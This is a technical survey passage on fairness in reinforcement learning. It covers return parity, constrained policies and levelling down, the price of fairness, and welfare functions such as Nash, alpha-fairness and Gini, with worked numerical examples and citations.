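Groups with the same reward function and policy can have different returns. Suppose γ = 0.9, and each step gives a reward of 1 in a good state and 0 in a bad state. If group 0 spends 60% of its discounted time in the good state and group 1 spends 50%, their returns are 6 and 5. The whole gap comes from the state term, as it does in the example where nobody can move.

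Chi and colleagues leave the reward term alone because they assume the groups' rewards are roughly equal. To reduce the policy term, they use one network to estimate action values for both groups. To reduce the state term, they give each group its own encoder, which turns a user's state into a list of features for the shared network. Training alternates between predicting rewards and making the two groups' features more similar. One version of the method measures the difference between the groups' features by the Wasserstein distance, the same kind of measure as W in the bisimulation formula. This version adjusts only the encoder of the group with the higher return, to do less harm to the other group. Another version uses the maximum mean discrepancy, which compares how similar features are within groups and between them.

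The theorem concerns the states that users reach, but the method aligns the network's descriptions of those states. Two groups can have similar descriptions and still be in different situations.

Chi and colleagues tested the method on users simulated from two sets of ratings. MovieLens has 1 million ratings of more than 4,000 films by more than 6,000 users, and Book-Crossing has over 1 million ratings of about 271,000 books. The groups were men and women, or older and younger users, with one group cut to a tenth of its size to imitate a minority. The recommender trained on 80% of the users and then made 32 recommendations to each of the others, starting with no data on them. Averaged over five runs, more frequent alignment narrowed the gap in returns but also lowered the overall return. The paper shows this only in learning curves, without final figures, so it is hard to judge how much overall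 return is lost for a given reduction in the gap.

### Benefits relative to need

Return parity compares totals, but groups may differ in how many of their members need a loan or a vaccine. Xu, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Adapting Static Fairness to Sequential Decision-Making*, therefore divide what a group receives by what it needs. The supply S_g might be the number of loans to creditworthy applicants in group g, and the demand D_g the number of creditworthy applicants. The group's long-term benefit rate is

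B_g = E[Σₜ γᵗ S_g(sₜ, aₜ)] / E[Σₜ γᵗ D_g(sₜ, aₜ)],

and the bias of a policy is the highest B_g minus the lowest. If there is only one step, this reduces to equal opportunity. Other choices of supply and demand give demographic parity.

Xu and colleagues show why it matters to total each group's acceptances and applicants over time before calculating its acceptance rate. On the first day, a bank refuses its only blue applicant and all 100 red ones. On the second, it accepts all 100 blue applicants and the only red one. The two groups have the same acceptance rate each day (0%, then 100%), so the daily gaps add up to zero. Over the two days, however, the bank has accepted 100 of 101 blue applicants and 1 of 101 red ones.

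Xu and colleagues also criticize Wen's and Chi's definitions this way, and the survey *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (Gohar, Tang and colleagues, 2024) describes them as sums of per-step measures. But as written, both definitions track a person from each group through the whole run. With 101 people per group, they would compare 100 loans with 1 and give the same gap. The problem arises only if someone applies them to a changing pool of applicants by adding up each day's rates.

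The numerator S and denominator D of B_g are both ordinary value functions, but their ratio has no Bellman equation. Xu and colleagues therefore use the quotient rule to write the gradient of the ratio as ∇S/D − S·∇D/D². Standard algorithms can estimate both ∇S and ∇D. In a lending simulation, Xu and colleagues' method reached a bias of 0.02, 87.5% lower than that of an algorithm trained only for reward.

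The rate does not measure how large the need is. A policy can score well by serving everyone in a group that has hardly any creditworthy members left, or by vaccinating in proportion to infections while infections rise sharply. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest adding a term for demand to the objective.

### Outcomes seen only for the accepted

To check equal opportunity, a bank must know which of the people it refused would have repaid, but it sees repayment only for people who got a loan. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, point out that measuring fairness only among accepted people is useless. Every creditworthy person in that set has been accepted, so their acceptance rate is 100% in both groups and the gap is always zero.

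They instead train a model to predict the missing outcomes, but its errors can make an unfair policy look fair. If r_g is the share of group g that the bank refuses, and ε_g the average error of the predictions for those people, then for the gap in average creditworthiness

apparent gap = true gap + (r₁ε₁ − r₀ε₀).

If the bank refuses half of each group, and the model overestimates repayment by 0.1 among the refused members of group 1 only, the apparent gap is off by 0.05, which equals the tolerance used in the experiments. Keeping the apparent gap and the error term each below half the tolerance guarantees that the true gap stays within it.

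Their algorithm, SELLF, estimates the error from accepted people who resemble those it refuses, so it has to keep accepting some doubtful applicants. In a lending simulation where the bank starts with 1,000, an algorithm trained only for reward ended with 1,625 and an equal-opportunity gap of 0.38. Xu's method, which could check fairness only among accepted people, reduced the gap only to 0.30. SELLF reduced it to 0.03, but the bank ended with 1,246, about 60% less profit than with the reward-only algorithm. In a simulation of school admissions, no algorithm reached the target of 0.05. SELLF got to 0.12, compared with 0.15 for the reward-only algorithm.

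### Equal approval or equal wealth

Palit, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating Eutopia*, built a lending simulator in which the lender's decisions also affect who applies. It has 12,000 men and 12,000 women, with starting wealth drawn from US income data. People in wealthier groups apply more often, and each approval encourages further applications from the same group. The table gives averages over ten runs for a learner that accounts for these reactions.

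| Lender's objective | Profit (millions) | Final wealth gap |
|---|---|---|
| Profit only | 7.50 | 1,181 |
| Profit, with a penalty for unequal opportunity | 7.44 | 1,087 |
| Profit, with a penalty for unequal wealth | 4.91 | 46.5 |

The equal-opportunity lender soon approved creditworthy men and women at nearly the same rate. The penalty then faded, and the lender went back to maximising profit. Men started out richer, applied four times as often and got four times as many loans per person. Equal opportunity covers only people who apply, so it does nothing for women who have stopped applying. By contrast, a penalty on the wealth gap stays active because the gap tends to reopen.

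The result depends on the learning algorithm. With an ordinary algorithm that did not account for people's reactions, the wealth penalty left an average gap of 745. The simulator also assumes that defaulting does not make a borrower poorer. This excludes the harm from over-lending that Liu and colleagues described, and may make generous lending look safer than it is.

La Malfa, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Aware Reinforcement Learning via Proximal Policy Optimization*, compare the returns of groups of agents. They call their main rule demographic parity, but it requires equal average expected returns for agents with and without a sensitive attribute, so it is closer to return parity. Their algorithm, Fair-PPO, subtracts a penalty from the usual objective:

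α · |gap in average past returns| + β · |gap in average estimated values|

α and β are weights. The second part lets the algorithm respond to a gap that is predicted but not yet observed.

In the hospital simulation, some patients have impaired mobility and need an escort. Plain PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, treated 106 patients a day, with a gap of 6.8 in average reward between patients with and without impaired mobility. The Fair-PPO setting with the smallest gap, 5.3, treated only 69 a day. SOTO, an earlier method that maximises a welfare function, treated 240 a day with a gap of 9.1. We can't tell from the gap alone which of these policies is best for impaired patients, because a gap can also shrink when the better-off group loses.

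### What group averages cannot see

A group's average return does not show how returns are distributed among its members. When Palit and colleagues trained their lender to raise the approval rate for creditworthy applicants in whichever group had the lower rate, the wealth gap between men and women averaged only 208, but a quarter of the men and a sixth of the women never got a loan. The average of 208 is also misleading, because the gap's standard deviation over the ten runs was 1,329, which is possible only if men were far ahead in some runs and women in others.

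La Malfa and colleagues found a similar pattern in a game where two teams grow and eat berries, and half of each team can move only every second turn. An earlier algorithm called FEN had the smallest gap between slow and fast agents. But it also had the most inequality across all agents, measured by the Gini index, and low average rewards, because its agents ate the berries faster than they grew back.

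People also belong to several groups at once. Suppose black women and white men each have an average return of 0, and black men and white women each have an average of 10. If the four groups are equally large, women and men both average 5, and so do black and white people. Return parity then holds for sex and for race, even though half the population averages 0. Researchers call this pattern fairness gerrymandering. Comparing every combination of attributes would reveal it, but ten yes-or-no attributes make 1,024 combinations, and many of them would have too few people for a reliable average.

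Finally, group fairness requires someone to define the groups and record who belongs to them. A recommender that equalises returns between men and women may still give low returns to people who share a dialect, disability or taste that was not recorded. Chi and colleagues mention an alternative by Hashimoto and colleagues (2018), which minimises the worst loss over a range of possible groups. This method needs no list of groups, but it protects only groups large enough to fall within that range.

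## Fairness as a constraint on the policy

A constraint is a way of imposing fairness, and it can impose any of the notions described so far. The controller solves a problem of the form

maximise J(π) subject to U(π) ≤ ε,

where J(π) is some return, U(π) measures how unfair the policy π is, and ε is the amount of unfairness that somebody has decided to tolerate. If U measures how differently the policy treats similar people, the constraint expresses individual fairness. If U is the gap between two groups' returns, it expresses return parity. U can also be the amount by which the worst-off agent's value falls short of some minimum, and the constraint then guarantees every agent that minimum.

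The alternative is to make fairness part of the objective, for example by maximising a welfare function, which handles trade-offs differently from a constraint. In the two-job problem, job 1 gets a share p of the turns, and the jobs earn 4p and 1 − p per turn. Suppose the scheduler maximises the sum but must keep the gap between their earnings to 1 or less. It chooses p = 0.4, and the jobs earn 1.6 and 0.6. The constraint rules out a gap of 1.1 however much that would raise the sum, and it gives the scheduler no reason to narrow the gap below 1.

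The scheduler could instead maximise the sum minus ν times the gap. With ν below 0.6 it still gives job 1 every turn, and with ν above 0.6 it closes the gap completely. No fixed ν makes p = 0.4 the unique optimum. Algorithms that enforce a constraint through a penalty therefore adjust ν during training, raising it while the gap exceeds ε and lowering it otherwise.

### Equal returns to within ε

A constrained Markov decision process is, as *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) defines it, an ordinary decision process with added limits on expected costs. Satija, Lazaric and colleagues (2023), in *Group Fairness in Reinforcement Learning*, adapt this idea to groups. Their condition is return parity between every pair of groups i and j,

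|Jᵢ(π) − Jⱼ(π)| ≤ ε

where Jᵢ is the expected return of a member of group i over a run of H steps.

The decision-maker's reward may match the groups' reward, as in a maze where both the designer and the agents want to reach the goal quickly. It may also differ, as in the lending model of Wen and colleagues.

If the decision-maker knows all the rewards and probabilities, a linear program again finds the best fair policy. It uses one occupancy measure for each group, and the fairness condition adds two linear inequalities per pair of groups. To apply a version of equal opportunity, Satija and colleagues split each group into qualified and unqualified members and compare only the qualified ones.

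One test of this approach used a lending simulation where a refusal can lower the credit scores of the disadvantaged group. The policy that maximised profit left a gap of 50 approved loans between the groups and earned the bank 13.64. With ε = 0.11, the gap fell to 10 loans and the bank earned 13.58, 0.4% less.

### Staying fair while learning

A learner that does not know the rewards and transition probabilities can violate the fairness constraint by mistake. Satija and colleagues want every policy the learner tries, including the early ones, to be fair. For each pair of groups, their algorithm therefore combines an optimistic estimate of one group's return with a pessimistic estimate of the other's, and does the same with the groups swapped.

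Suppose ε = 1, and the data so far show that group A's return under some policy is between 4.8 and 5.4, and group B's is between 4.6 and 5.0. The gap can be at most 5.4 − 4.6 = 0.8, so the learner may use the policy. If B's return could be as low as 4.2, the gap could be 1.2, and the learner must avoid the policy for now, even if its best estimate of the gap is below 1.

The algorithm gets the upper end of each range by adding a margin to the estimated reward, and the lower end by subtracting it. The margin for each state and action shrinks as the algorithm gathers more data on them. Among the policies that pass the test, the algorithm picks the one with the highest optimistic estimate of the decision-maker's reward, which encourages it to explore. Satija and colleagues prove that, with high probability, no policy breaks the rule in any of K runs, and that regret grows as √K.

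The guarantee depends on a policy that the decision-maker already knows to be fair. Without one, the first run could be unfair. The learner uses this initial policy until it has enough data to trust others. The initial policy's gap, ε₀, must be strictly smaller than ε, because the difference between them limits how much the learner can explore. When that difference is small, halving it quadruples the bound on the number of runs that use the initial policy.

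In the lending example, the initial policy gives everyone a loan, which makes the gap in loans zero. But this kind of over-lending lowered borrowers' scores in the model of Liu and colleagues. Satija and colleagues acknowledge that assuming a fair initial policy is a strong requirement, and suggest that a learner might extract one from records of decisions made under a fair policy.

Satija and colleagues tested the algorithm on a simulated river with seven positions in a row and the largest reward at the far end. One group moves less reliably and usually starts one position further back. Over 20,000 runs, the algorithm broke the rule 3 times, compared with about 2,500 times for a learner that relied on its best estimates. However, the margins required by the theory would have kept the learner on its initial policy for millions of runs, so they multiplied the margins by 0.0003. The proof does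 not cover this version of the algorithm.

### A constraint at every step

A limit on the gap in total returns allows a policy to favour one group now and the other later. Suppose a bank lends to everyone in group A and no one in group B for five years, and then does the reverse for five years. Each person gets five loans, so the policy satisfies any limit on the gap in undiscounted totals. With a discount factor of 0.9, the delay reduces group B's total to 2.4, compared with 4.1 for group A, but a large enough ε would still permit the policy.

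Deng, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Stepwise Fairness Constraints*, rule out such schedules by requiring demographic parity at every step. A second version requires equal opportunity instead. In both, the decision-maker maximises its total reward over the run, subject to the fairness condition.

If acceptance rates are equal at every step, the expected number of acceptances per person is equal too. The reverse is not true, so the stepwise rule leaves the decision-maker fewer policies to choose from. It also prevents the decision-maker from making up for past unfairness. For example, a bank that refused group B last year cannot favour B this year. But when only qualified applicants are compared, equal rates at every step do not ensure equal rates overall, as in the earlier example of the blue and red applicants.

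The stepwise rule for acceptance rates is linear in the occupancy measure. The problem is still hard to solve, because the decision-maker sees a person's features but not whether the person is qualified. The policy must therefore treat people with the same features alike, whether or not they are qualified, and this condition is quadratic. Such problems are NP-hard in general, meaning no known method solves all of them efficiently. Deng and colleagues used a commercial solver with a limit of five minutes per problem.

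Their algorithm still allows some violations. The bound on the average violation shrinks roughly as k^(−1/3) after k runs, so halving it takes eight times as many runs. In a lending simulation with FICO data, the algorithm achieved smaller gaps than a penalty-based method for the same reward to the lender. Deng and colleagues note that no such constraint solves the problem of delayed harm, which they attribute to a mismatch between the lender's reward and the groups' well-being.

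### Levelling down

The main objection to parity constraints is that a policy can satisfy them by making the better-off group worse off. Satija and colleagues illustrate this with a grid of four rooms. "Circle" agents start in the upper left corner and "diamond" agents in the lower left, at a similar distance from the goal. Circles always move where they intend to, while diamonds often slip, so circles reach the goal sooner when the policy is unconstrained. Adding a parity constraint makes circles take slightly longer routes, and both groups then need about the same time.

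The diamonds gain nothing from this, because the two groups do not interact and the unconstrained policy already gets the diamonds to the goal as quickly as possible. The same is true whenever the groups do not affect each other, the policy can treat them separately, and the decision-maker shares their reward. The unconstrained optimum then gives each group its highest possible return, so a parity constraint can only lower a group's return.

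In the river simulation, the returns without the fairness constraint are 0.42 for the less reliable group and 3.19 for the other. When the permitted gap is about 1.1, the best fair policy cuts the second group's return by more than half, to about 1.5, without raising the first group's return.

*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) calls this "levelling down" and objects that it causes avoidable harm to better-off groups without directly benefiting anyone else. Satija and colleagues raise the problem themselves. They would rather have improved the worse-off group's results, and they warn against using their algorithms where this notion of fairness is unsuitable. In one of their maze experiments, small agents could take a shortcut that was too narrow for large ones. The fair algorithms delayed the small agents' learning until the large agents could reach the goal consistently.

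Parity can be achieved without levelling down. The two jobs share one machine, so every turn that job 1 loses can go to job 2. A bank that cares only about profit may refuse people who want loans, and a constraint can make it lend to more of them. But if the constraint is only on the gap between groups, the bank can close it by lending more to one group or less to the other, and it will choose whichever costs it less.

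One remedy is to set a minimum return for each group instead of a maximum gap, since lowering somebody's return never helps to meet a minimum. But this allows any amount of inequality above the minimum. *Boosted Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which has applications in healthcare, uses an objective under which the best-performing agents cannot become worse off. *Group Fairness in Reinforcement Learning via Multi-Objective Rewards* (Blandin and Kash, 2024) moves fairness into the objective. The reward rises with the decision-maker's utility and the groups' qualifications, and falls as the difference in qualifications between groups grows. With suitable settings, the method is guaranteed to respect a "no-harm" principle.

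Satija and colleagues suggest, but do not test, changing the environment as well as the policy. In the maze, a designer could pay to widen the shortcut so that large agents would reach the goal sooner without making small ones worse off. Learning both is harder, because data from the old maze may be useless in the new one.

### Choosing ε

The limit ε is in the same units as the return, so its value is meaningful only for a particular problem. Satija and colleagues used ε = 0.5 in the maze and values from 500 to 10,000 for a simulated running robot. The gap between groups can also grow with the length of the run. If one group gets 0.1 more per step, the gap is 0.5 after five steps and 10 after a hundred, so a policy that meets a limit of 1 over five steps violates it over a hundred. Dividing the return by the number of steps avoids this, as does multiplying discounted returns by 1 − γ, which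 Wen and colleagues do.

A constrained learner also tends to end up about as unfair as its constraint allows. In the experiments of *Group-Sensitive Offline Contextual Bandits* (2025), whose method learns from records of past decisions, the gap in rewards ended up around the chosen ε. The method obtained higher rewards than RobinHood, an earlier method, with a similar gap. ε is therefore better treated as the gap that will probably result than as a safety margin.

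If ε is too small, there may be no fair policy, and the linear program then has no solution. This happens in Chi and colleagues' example, where nobody can leave their starting state. Satija and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming a fair initial policy. Accepting everyone always satisfies Deng and colleagues' rule, because the rule concerns acceptance rates rather than what people gain from being accepted.

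### The price of fairness

Jabbari and Wang (2026), in *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections*, define the price of fairness as the share of its return that a decision-maker loses by following the best fair policy instead of the best policy overall. They take the worst case over all problems of a given kind. In the two-job problem, the highest possible sum is 4. Exact equality lowers it to 1.6, a price of 60%, and allowing a gap of 1 lowers it to 2.2, a price of 45%.

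Their model is close to the lending model of Liu and colleagues. A policy is fair if it leaves the mean credit scores of the two groups at most ε apart. This rule compares the groups' final credit scores rather than the rewards people collect along the way.

For a single round of lending, the share of profit the lender loses to the constraint can approach 100% as ε approaches zero. In a simplified version of the proof, two groups start with almost the same mean score. Everyone in group A would repay a loan, which would earn the lender a profit and raise the borrower's score by 1. Loans to group B bring no profit and no change in score on average. The lender can let A's mean rise by only ε, so it can lend to only a share ε of A. With ε = 0.1, it loses 90% of its profit. This is also levelling down, since most of group A loses its loans and group B gains nothing.

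Jabbari and Wang show that the price can be this high even if the groups have nearly identical scores, as long as the lender never makes loans that both lose money and lower scores. But the permitted gap ε must then be tiny. If only 1% of group A can borrow, their gains raise A's mean by about 0.01 at most, so the constraint costs the lender nothing when ε is much larger than that.

The share of profit a lender gives up for fairness can become small over many rounds. Jabbari and Wang study an "investment" policy that lends to people whose scores would rise on average, including some on whom the lender at first loses money. Borrowers are most profitable once they reach the maximum score. The early losses are a fixed amount, so they become a smaller share of total profit as the rounds continue. If the lender could earn 10 per round and investing costs it 100 in total, it gives up 50% of its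 profit over 20 rounds and 1% over 1,000. Similarly, Valdrighi and colleagues note that when a constraint applies at every step, a decision-maker can steer the population towards states where fairness reduces its returns less.

The proofs rely on strong assumptions. In one version, borrowers must rarely default, and each success must cut a borrower's chance of default by at least two-thirds. In another, the lender makes several loans to each person before updating the score. Jabbari and Wang also simulated a million people over 100 rounds, without the assumption about falling default rates. The investment policy narrowed the gap between the groups and earned more than both a policy that maximised immediate profit and one that equalised the groups' expected mean scores at every round.

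The policy never lends to people whose scores are so low that a loan would probably lower them further, so ε has to be large enough to cover the gap that these people leave. The proofs appear to underestimate this gap. They assume that the people who reach the maximum score cancel out between the groups, which is true only if both groups have the same share of them. Suppose 90% of group A and 60% of group B start at 80 points out of 100, and everyone else starts at 20, too low for a loan. The mean scores are 74 and 56. After many rounds, the borrowers have reached 100 and the others, who have never had a loan, are still at 20. The means are now 92 and 68, so the gap has grown from 18 to 24 points.

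## Fairness defined on the agents' value functions

Under value-based fairness, the controller chooses the policy that maximises

F(V₁, V₂, …, V_N),

where Vᵢ is agent i's value from the start state and F is a welfare function. Unlike with a fairness constraint, nobody has to set a tolerance ε, and the controller has no separate reward of its own. Most of the ethical judgement goes into F, which determines how much of one agent's return the controller should give up to raise another's.

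### From data rates to returns

The approach comes from research on computer networks, where many connections share links of limited capacity. Kelly, Maulloo and Tan (1998), in *Rate control in communication networks*, showed that simple rules for adjusting data rates can settle at an optimum with a property called proportional fairness. A list of rates x* is proportionally fair if, for every other feasible list x,

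Σᵢ (xᵢ − xᵢ*) / xᵢ* ≤ 0.

In other words, the percentage gains and losses from switching to any other allocation add up to zero or less.

Mo and Walrand (2000), in *Fair End-to-End Window-Based Congestion Control*, discuss a connection that crosses two links and shares each with one other connection. Suppose each link has a capacity of 1. If the long connection gets rate x, the other two get 1 − x each, so the total rate is largest when the long connection gets nothing. Max-min fairness gives all three a rate of ½, but the long connection then uses twice as much capacity as either of the others. Proportional fairness gives the long connection ⅓ and the others ⅔ each. Moving from there to equal rates would raise the long connection's rate by 50% and lower each of the others by 25%, so the percentage changes add up to zero. Mo and Walrand say it is controversial which allocation is fair.

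Alpha-fairness is a family of solutions in which the network maximises the sum of xᵢ^(1−α)/(1 − α), or of log xᵢ when α = 1, where xᵢ is user i's allocation. Proportional fairness is the case α = 1, and the solution approaches max-min fairness as α grows. Some users can also be given more weight than others. In a 1997 paper by Kelly, such weights depended on how much each user chose to pay, according to a summary in ICIR's *Global Optimization with End-to-End Congestion*. Work on fairness between agents usually gives every agent the same weight.

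In reinforcement learning, the agents' values take the place of the data rates, and the set of values that some policy can achieve takes the place of the link capacities. Zhang and Shah, in *Fairness in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision-Making* (2014), applied max-min fairness to values in this way. Their "regularised maximin" objective is

min Vᵢ + ε · (V₁ + … + V_N)/N,

where ε is a very small positive number. The first term raises the lowest value, and the second chooses between policies with the same lowest value.

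They tested it on a simulated production line, where four work cells share 20 units of a resource and can pass units to their neighbours. The table gives each cell's expected discounted reward.

| Work cell | No sharing | Largest sum | Regularised maximin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 180 | 117 | 251 |
| 2 | 198 | 184 | 251 |
| 3 | 216 | 291 | 251 |
| 4 | 235 | 444 | 251 |
| Total | 830 | 1,036 | 1,002 |

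Equalising the cells' values puts their sum only 3% below the maximum. The policy with the largest sum leaves cells 1 and 2 worse off than if no cell had shared anything, so they would have reason not to take part. However, the slowest cells largely determine a production line's output, so raising the lowest value would benefit the factory even if fairness did not matter.

Later work changed the welfare function. Siddique, Weng and Zimmer used generalised Gini welfare in *Learning Fair Policies in Multiobjective (Deep) Reinforcement Learning* (2020). Mandal and Gan argued for Nash welfare in *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2023), and Ju and colleagues adopted the whole alpha-fair family.

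### The main welfare functions

| Welfare function | Formula |
|---|---|
| Sum | V₁ + … + V_N |
| Max-min | the lowest Vᵢ |
| Nash welfare | V₁ × … × V_N |
| Alpha-fairness | Σ Vᵢ^(1−α) / (1 − α), or Σ log Vᵢ if α = 1 |
| Power mean | (Σ Vᵢᵏ / N)^(1/k), with k ≤ 1 |
| Generalised Gini welfare | w₁V₍₁₎ + … + w_N V₍N₎ |

In the last row, V₍₁₎ is the lowest value, V₍₂₎ the next lowest and so on. The weights add up to 1, and none is larger than the one before it.

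These functions largely overlap. Alpha-fairness is the sum at α = 0 and Nash welfare at α = 1, and it approaches max-min as α grows. A power mean with k = 1 − α ranks policies the same way as alpha-fairness, with the geometric mean as the case k = 0, but its result is in the same units as the returns. For example, the values (2, 0.5) have a geometric mean of 1, so Nash welfare ranks them equal to (1, 1). Gini welfare ranks policies by the sum of the agents' values when the weights are equal, and it is max-min when all the weight is on the lowest value. Zhang and Shah's objective amounts to Gini welfare with one large weight and N − 1 small, equal ones.

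Cousins and colleagues explain the two extremes with a story about someone who designs a society and must then live in it. The best plan is to maximise the average if the designer will get a place at random, and the lowest value if an adversary will choose the place. They also point out that maximising the sum can justify very low returns for some agents if others gain enough, while max-min can devote everything to an agent who is hard to help. If job 2 in the two-job problem earned 0.01 per turn on the machine instead of 1, max-min would give it 99.75% of the turns, and both jobs would earn about 0.01. The functions between the extremes are called prioritarian, because they give priority to worse-off agents without ignoring everyone else.

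### Efficiency, impartiality and transfers

Siddique and colleagues require a fair solution to have three properties.

Efficiency means that one policy must have higher welfare than another if it gives every agent at least as much value and gives at least one agent more. This rules out levelling down, since lowering one agent's value without raising anyone else's always lowers welfare.

Impartiality means that only the values matter, not which agent has which, so (4, 0) and (0, 4) must be equally good. Siddique and colleagues derive this from the principle of "equal treatment of equals", assuming that all the agents are equals in the relevant sense.

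The Pigou-Dalton transfer principle requires welfare to rise when the controller moves value from a better-off agent to a worse-off one, as long as the amount is smaller than the gap between them and nobody else's value changes. For example, a change from (3, 1) to (2, 2) must raise welfare. Cousins and colleagues use a weaker version, in which such a transfer must never lower welfare.

All the functions in the table are impartial. The sum is efficient but meets only the weaker transfer principle, since a transfer leaves it unchanged. Max-min also meets only the weaker version when there are three or more agents, because moving reward from the richest agent to the second-poorest does not change the lowest value. It is also inefficient, since it ranks (1, 1) and (1, 2) equally. Zhang and Shah added their second term to fix this. Gini welfare has all three properties if its weights are positive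 and each is strictly smaller than the one before.

Nash welfare and the other alpha-fair functions with α above 0 also have all three properties, as long as every value is positive. With zeros, Nash welfare ranks (4, 0) and (2, 0) equally, because both have a product of 0. If every policy gives some agent a value of 0, it ranks all policies equally. Ju and colleagues avoid this by assuming every reward is above a small positive minimum.

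The transfer principle applies only when the total stays the same, which is rare in practice. In the two-job problem, giving a turn to job 2 instead of job 1 lowers job 1's reward by 4 and raises job 2's by 1. None of the three properties determines whether that exchange is worthwhile, so they allow any split from giving job 1 every turn to equalising the jobs' earnings.

### The two jobs under each welfare function

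Job 1 gets a share p of the turns and earns 4p per turn on average, and job 2 earns 1 − p. Under alpha-fairness, the best share is the one at which a slightly larger p would add as much welfare through job 1 as it takes away through job 2:

4 · (4p)^(−α) = (1 − p)^(−α), which gives p/(1 − p) = 4^((1−α)/α).

| α | Share of turns for job 1 | Job 1, per turn | Job 2, per turn | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
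| approaching 0 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 1/2 | 4/5 | 3.2 | 0.2 | 3.4 |
| 1 (Nash welfare) | 1/2 | 2 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 2 |
| approaching infinity | 1/5 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.6 |

An extra unit of return for an agent with value V adds V^(−α) to welfare, so it adds 2^α times as much for an agent with half the value. A turn for job 2 brings a quarter of the reward that a turn for job 1 does, so it is worthwhile only if a unit of return adds at least four times as much welfare for job 2. The controller therefore keeps giving job 2 more turns until job 1's return is 4^(1/α) times job 2's, which is 16 times at α = ½, four times at α = 1 and twice at α = 2.

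Maximizing Nash welfare gives the jobs equal numbers of turns, regardless of how much each earns per turn. The job that earns more per turn gets more turns when α is below 1. It gets fewer when α is above 1, because the controller compensates the other job for its low earnings.

Gini welfare behaves quite differently. Let w be the weight on the worse-off job, so that the other job has weight 1 − w. When p is above 1/5, job 2 is worse off, and welfare is

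w(1 − p) + (1 − w) · 4p = w + (4 − 5w)p.

This is a straight line in p. If w is below 0.8, the line slopes upwards, so the controller gives job 1 every turn. If w is above 0.8, it slopes downwards, and the best choice is p = 1/5, where the jobs earn the same. (Below 1/5, job 1 earns less than job 2, and welfare rises with p.) The returns therefore jump from (4, 0) to (0.8, 0.8) as w passes 0.8. At exactly 0.8, every share from 1/5 to 1 is equally good. The best choice under Zhang and Shah's objective also jumps, from equal earnings when ε is below ⅔ to every turn for job 1 when ε is above it.

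The jump happens because Gini welfare is piecewise linear, as Siddique and colleagues note. The achievable returns in this problem also lie on a straight line, so the best point is at one end of the line or at the point of equality. More options can make the jumps smaller. If the scheduler could also run both jobs at once, with rewards (2, 0.7), the Gini optimum would be (4, 0) for w below about 0.74, (2, 0.7) for w between 0.74 and 0.87, and about (0.87, 0.87) above that.

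A designer who wants a moderate compromise may therefore find that no Gini weight produces one. Alpha-fairness gives a smooth range of compromises here, but not in every problem. *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (Kim, Moondra and colleagues, 2025) warns that a small change in the exponent k of a power mean can lead to a very different policy.

They therefore compute a small set of policies, so that for every k some policy in the set achieves at least a chosen fraction c of the best possible welfare. The number of policies needed grows at most in proportion to log(R)/log(1/c), where R is the ratio of the highest possible reward to the lowest. This bound does not depend on the number of agents. In a healthcare example, where staff decide which patients to contact, three policies were enough for c = 0.6. The staff can then compare how each policy affects different age and education groups,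 which is easier than debating the exponent. Siddique, Li and Cao (2026), in *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, do something similar for Gini welfare, using one neural network to learn policies for many weights.

### Four axioms that leave only Nash welfare

Mandal and Gan instead try to settle the choice by argument. They propose four axioms for any measure of a policy's fairness:

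| Axiom | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Pareto optimality | A policy that is better for someone and worse for nobody ranks higher (efficiency) |
| Anonymity | Swapping the agents' reward functions changes nothing (impartiality) |
| Continuity | If policy B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A's and C's occupancy measures ranks equal to B |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives with neutrality | The ranking of two policies depends only on the ratio between each agent's values under them |

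If a change of policy doubles agent 1's value and halves agent 2's, the last axiom (the ratio axiom, for short) requires that we judge the change the same way whatever values the agents started with.

Mandal and Gan prove that, if every state has at least four actions, any measure that meets all four axioms ranks policies by the product of the agents' values. The proof adapts a 1979 argument by Kaneko and Nakamura and applies to positive values. It has four steps:

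1. To compare two lists of values x and y, they imagine a problem in which one action always gives the agents rewards in proportion to x and another always gives rewards in proportion to y. The list whose action has the higher welfare ranks higher. The ratio axiom ensures that nothing else in the problem affects this ranking.
2. They then give each list x a score. One action gives every agent the same high reward, above anything in x, and another gives every agent the same low reward, below anything in x. By Pareto optimality, x ranks between the two. By continuity, some mixture of the two actions ranks equal to x. The mixture gives every agent the same amount, and that amount is the score. Pareto optimality also ensures that x has only one score.
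3. Multiplying one agent's entries in both x and y by the same number leaves all the ratios unchanged, so by the ratio axiom it leaves the ranking unchanged too. A theorem by Osborne (1976) shows that the score must then be an increasing function of a product x₁^c₁ × … × x_N^c_N.
4. By anonymity, the exponents c₁, …, c_N must all be equal, which leaves the plain product.

The proof needs four actions because it has to compare x, y, the high reward and the low reward in a single problem.

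A two-agent example shows how the ratio axiom and anonymity lead to ranking lists by the product of their values. Suppose (2, 0.5) ranked above (1, 1). Halving agent 1's values and doubling agent 2's preserves the ranking under the ratio axiom, so (1, 1) would rank above (0.5, 2). But by anonymity (0.5, 2) is as good as (2, 0.5), so (2, 0.5) would rank above itself. The opposite assumption fails in the same way. The two lists must therefore be equally good, and both have a product of 1.

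The other welfare functions all break the ratio axiom. Mandal and Gan show this for max-min and Gini welfare by comparing two policies, A and B, before and after multiplying agent 2's rewards by four. The table gives the values per step and the policy that each welfare function ranks higher.

| | Values under A | Values under B | Max-min | Gini, w = 0.8 | Sum | Nash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
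| Original rewards | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.75, 0.375) | A | A | B | B |
| Agent 2's rewards × 4 | (0.5, 2) | (0.75, 1.5) | B | B | A | B |

In both rows, moving from A to B raises agent 1's value by half and lowers agent 2's by a quarter, but only Nash welfare ranks A and B the same way in both. Max-min violates Pareto optimality as well as the ratio axiom, whereas Gini welfare with strictly decreasing positive weights violates only the ratio axiom. Alpha-fairness with any finite α other than 1 satisfies the other three axioms, so by the theorem it must violate the ratio axiom too.

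### Rejecting the ratio axiom

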